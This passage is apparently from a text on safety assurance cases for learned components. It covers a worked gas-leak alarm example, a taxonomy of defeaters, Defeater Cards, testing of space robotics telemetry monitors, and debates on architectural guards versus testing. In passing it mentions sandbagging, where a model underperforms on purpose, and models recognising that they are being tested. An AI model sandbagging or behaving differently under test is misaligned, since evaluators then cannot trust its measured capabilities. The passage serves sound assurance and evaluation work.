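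Next, the team sets thresholds. To test for the effect of the pumps, it releases air while they are running and requires the alarm to detect 59 independent releases in a row. An alarm that detects less than 95% of leaks would do this less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. To deal with the divided clips, the team keeps all the clips from each release in the same set, retrains the network and requires it to detect at least 95% of the test leaks. Suppose that the alarm passes both tests.

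When the team asks for results by situation, it finds that all 59 releases took place in dry weather. It adds 20 in heavy rain, and the alarm detects 12 of them. If it rains heavily 5% of the time, and the alarm detects every leak in dry weather, the overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 100\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 98\%$$

The original claim could still be true, but the alarm would be much less reliable for someone working in the rain. The company narrows the claim to exclude heavy rain and sends out patrols with handheld detectors when it rains.

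The company also has an older alarm that misses 10% of leaks. If the new one misses 4%, and the two fail independently, both miss 4% × 10% = 0.4% of leaks. But they use the same microphones. If ice or dirt blocks the microphones 1% of the time, both alarms miss about 1.4% of leaks, more than three times as many.

The team then considers whether each difference between the tests and real leaks would make the score too high or too low. A drilled nozzle may hiss more loudly than a worn seal, which would make the score too high. This is dangerous because the company is claiming that the alarm works. Each test release lasted only 20 seconds, although the claim allows 30, which may make the score too low. That is a safer error, so the team pays to record worn seals first.

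Two events would reopen the settled doubts: a new pump, which changes the background noise, and a new version of the network.

Although this network cannot decide to fail a test, the question about recognising tests is useful because it makes the team look for anything that distinguishes a test from a real leak. The team finds that the test valve clicks before every release, and the network may have learned to respond to the click.

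| Source of the doubt | Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the data | Unless the network responds to silent pumps | Undercuts | 59 releases with the pumps running and no miss |
| History of the data | Unless clips of one release are in both the training and test sets | Undermines | Separate the releases, retrain and still detect 95% |
| Results by situation | Unless the leak happens in heavy rain | Undercuts | Narrow the claim and send out patrols |
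| Shared evidence | Unless blocked microphones disable both alarms | Undercuts | Play a test sound through a loudspeaker every hour |
| Direction of error | Unless real leaks are quieter than test releases | Undercuts | Record worn seals, and until then state a residual doubt |
| Reopening | Unless a new pump or network changes the result | Undercuts | Repeat the 59 releases after either change |
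| Recognising the test | Unless the network responds to the click of the valve | Undercuts | Detect leaks without the click and ignore the click alone |

Six of the seven defeaters undercut an inference. The company's 96% may be accurate for the test and still be weak evidence about leaks in the running plant.

### A taxonomy and a card for recording doubts

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* provides a general list that can guide the search. It draws its defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers and from the researchers' own experience with small drones, and groups them into seven categories: faulty logic, operating conditions, the validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, attackers, and uncertainty.

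Doubts about learned components fall under the validity of evidence, a category with four entries: machine learning, data drift, inadequate metrics, and testing. The example for machine learning is a model of wind conditions whose training data leave out the local winds around tall buildings. The entries cover unrepresentative data, distribution shift, and proxy metrics, and the accompanying text mentions robustness.

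The taxonomy has no entry for leakage or for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Its category for attackers covers malicious people, such as someone who jams a drone's radio, but not sandbagging models. The general entries are sometimes more useful. Under faulty logic, for instance, the taxonomy lists arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a battery must be healthy because it has never had a fault. Someone who treats a model's ten failed cyberattacks as proof that it can't carry one out makes the same mistake.

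Gohar and colleagues later developed Defeater Cards, which help a team record the doubts that the taxonomy helps it think of. The group derived 16 criteria for good documentation from 46 papers. A card gives the defeater's version, date and status, followed by sections headed what, why, who, when, where and how. These sections cover, among other things, the assumptions behind the doubt, the expertise of the people who raised it, what would trigger it and what risk remains.

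One example card concerns a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. It combines radar, cameras and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagree, the system may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions.

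The card makes it easy to check the proposed remedy, which is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This may help against glare, but it does not address the other causes listed on the card, partly hidden objects and radar clutter. The card rightly leaves the defeater open and lists a remaining risk of missed aircraft.

For a learned component, the version and the triggers are especially valuable because they show when a team has to revisit a settled doubt. The card has no separate fields for the direction of error or for pieces of evidence that share a weakness, so a team would have to add them.

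Gohar and colleagues also complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Automatic tools can produce such defeaters in large numbers. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 defeaters that an AI tool generated for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator. One is that the car's "black box" radar and machine learning may not keep a safe distance, because nobody has analysed how they work inside. The same objection applies to almost any learned component. The defeater doesn't specify a condition under which the car would get too close, so a team cannot turn it into a test.

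### Searching for doubts during development

In one space robotics project, the team looks for defeaters from the start. The space company MDA Space and the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs are studying a learned component that looks for anomalies in data from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. Operators on the ground receive its results together with those of ordinary rules, and also do their own review. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team uses eliminative argumentation during development and chooses what to evaluate next based on the doubts that remain open.

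Their main principle is that the system should be less risky with the component than without it. Applying this principle means considering the operators as well as the model. One defeater is that operators may stop paying attention to the alarms because too many are false. A team that began with the model's accuracy could easily overlook this.

*Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to turn such doubts into tests. One uses metamorphic relations, which state how the output should respond to a given change in the input. For example, if the model correctly treats an event as normal, it should still do so when the event happens a second later. If someone adds enough random outliers, the model should report an anomaly. The project has 15 such relations.

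In preliminary results, the best models failed 30 out of 150 tests for each of five relations. A failure may mean that the model is brittle or that the engineers' expectation was wrong, so someone has to examine each one. The counts are identical, so the failures may have a common cause, such as one model that fails every time. If so, the five results are not independent evidence.

The other method is combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of values for any $t$ inputs. For example, three on-off inputs have eight possible settings, but four well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. The early results below are averages over several good models. Sensitivity is the share of anomalies the model detects, and specificity is the share of normal events it treats as normal.

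| Inputs combined ($t$) | Tests | Passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 441 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,384 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 3,970 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 50.0% |

A pass rate above 96% looks good beside a specificity of 50%, but the two figures are compatible only if hardly any tests contained normal events. Let $N$ be the number that did in the largest set, where the models passed 3,834.4 tests on average. Then

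$$0.967\,(3970 - N) + 0.5\,N \approx 3834.4 \quad\text{so}\quad N \approx 10$$

Allowing for rounding, $N$ is between about 6 and 14. The specificity was therefore estimated from roughly ten tests, and the true value could easily be much higher or lower than 50%. Most data from a working robotic arm are presumably normal, and false alarms on normal data would make operators stop paying attention. The tests so far provide very little evidence about this defeater. The team recorded it while the work was still going on, so they can add normal events to the tests before anyone relies on the results.

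### Architecture or behavioural evidence

Even a thorough search does not settle how much confidence test results can support. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that critical systems require a nearly complete understanding of how their critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI and machine learning. They propose trusting such components as little as possible and guarding them with several layers of simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional methods.

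Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that developers should aim for the safe use of AI instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. They consider testing insufficient because engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. This knowledge lets engineers draw conclusions about inputs that nobody has tested.

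Their argument is strongest for language models, which they expect to have huge numbers of individually rare defects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 10,000 defects, each of which causes a failure once in a million uses, so the model fails in 1% of uses. If the developers find and repair 100 of these defects, the failure rate falls only to 0.99%. Each repair removes a defect, but the list of repairs could make the model look far safer than it is.

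One argument for statistical evidence is that testers can measure a failure rate without knowing why failures happen. Under the assumptions of the formula used for the camera sensor, supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 devices accumulate in 30 hours of operation. For a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, the same devices would have to run without failure for more than 340 years.

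Much of the dispute therefore depends on how rare failures have to be. Statistical evidence can be enough where an occasional failure is tolerable, for instance because a person will notice it. Where a failure could kill many people, Bloomfield and Rushby are right that tests alone will rarely be enough.

For an ordinary list-sorting routine, Diemert and colleagues allow moderate confidence after engineers have inspected and tested the code, and higher confidence only after a formal proof. A learned component has neither readable code nor a full specification to prove it against, so by the same standard it would seldom deserve more than moderate confidence on its own.

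Unlike an analysis of the design, field evidence can reveal situations that the designers did not consider, as the school bus violations did. Diemert and colleagues let field reports count against a claim as well as for it, so confidence can fall while the system is in use.

Architecture does not remove the need for behavioural evidence either. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for perception may need AI, since ordinary software is poor at interpreting images. They want AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". If a checker is opaque, much of that demonstration would have to come from tests, which raise the usual doubts about data and shared failures. But the checker may have an easier task, and as with the camera sensor's monitor, two modest claims are easier to test than one very demanding claim.

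Guards also have defeaters. RobotCorp's safety case restricts which teams may use the AI agent, and Barrett and colleagues record the doubt that forbidden use might go undetected. For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it is hard to specify what a correct result is, which makes it hard to build a guard that checks for one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without any guard.

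For systems with a definite purpose, such as cars and alarms, it makes sense to add guards so that the learned component doesn't need to be as reliable, and then test whether it meets the lower requirement. Neither guards nor testing can yet support high confidence that a frontier model with many possible uses cannot cause severe harm.

### The objection to checklists

A list of typical doubts can create a false sense of completeness. Once a team has checked every item, it may stop thinking, and the safety case becomes a paperwork exercise like the one for the Nimrod aircraft. The paper proposing the taxonomy concedes that fixed categories may limit people's creativity, particularly with new kinds of defeater, and that a list drawn from published work may reinforce familiar patterns. The taxonomy has not yet been tested with users.

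The cases support this concern, since in each one someone could have completed the list and missed a serious problem. The defeater table for the camera sensor omits leakage, and the Bosch list omits faulty test equipment. A hospital that followed the NHS supplement would not have learned from it that the sepsis alarm's inputs revealed what clinicians suspected.

A team can also abuse a list deliberately, by leaving out or misclassifying serious doubts, or by choosing easy ones, to make a case look robust. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking". For example, a team that has resolved four out of six doubts can add a hundred trivial ones, resolve them all and report 104 out of 106, even though the two serious doubts remain unresolved.

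But a team without a written list still has preconceptions, because its members search from memory, and outsiders cannot see what they overlooked. A list does the most harm when people read it first and then look only for what it contains. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case avoided a similar problem by writing down their doubts separately before comparing them. A team can do the same and consult the list only afterwards.

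Diemert and colleagues also treat incompleteness as a defeater: "unless there is an unidentified doubt that should have been considered". The team can argue against this defeater by citing its members' experience and the method they used, but it cannot refute it. Some doubt therefore remains in the case, marked as residual, where readers can see it.

Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how large that doubt is. Suppose one group finds 12 defeaters, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's defeaters. If it also found about half of all defeaters, the total is about 20. The groups have found 16 between them, so about four are missing.

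This estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. Groups with the same training tend to find and miss the same defeaters, which makes the estimate too low. For the gas alarm, the second group should therefore include people who maintain the pumps, not only more machine-learning engineers.
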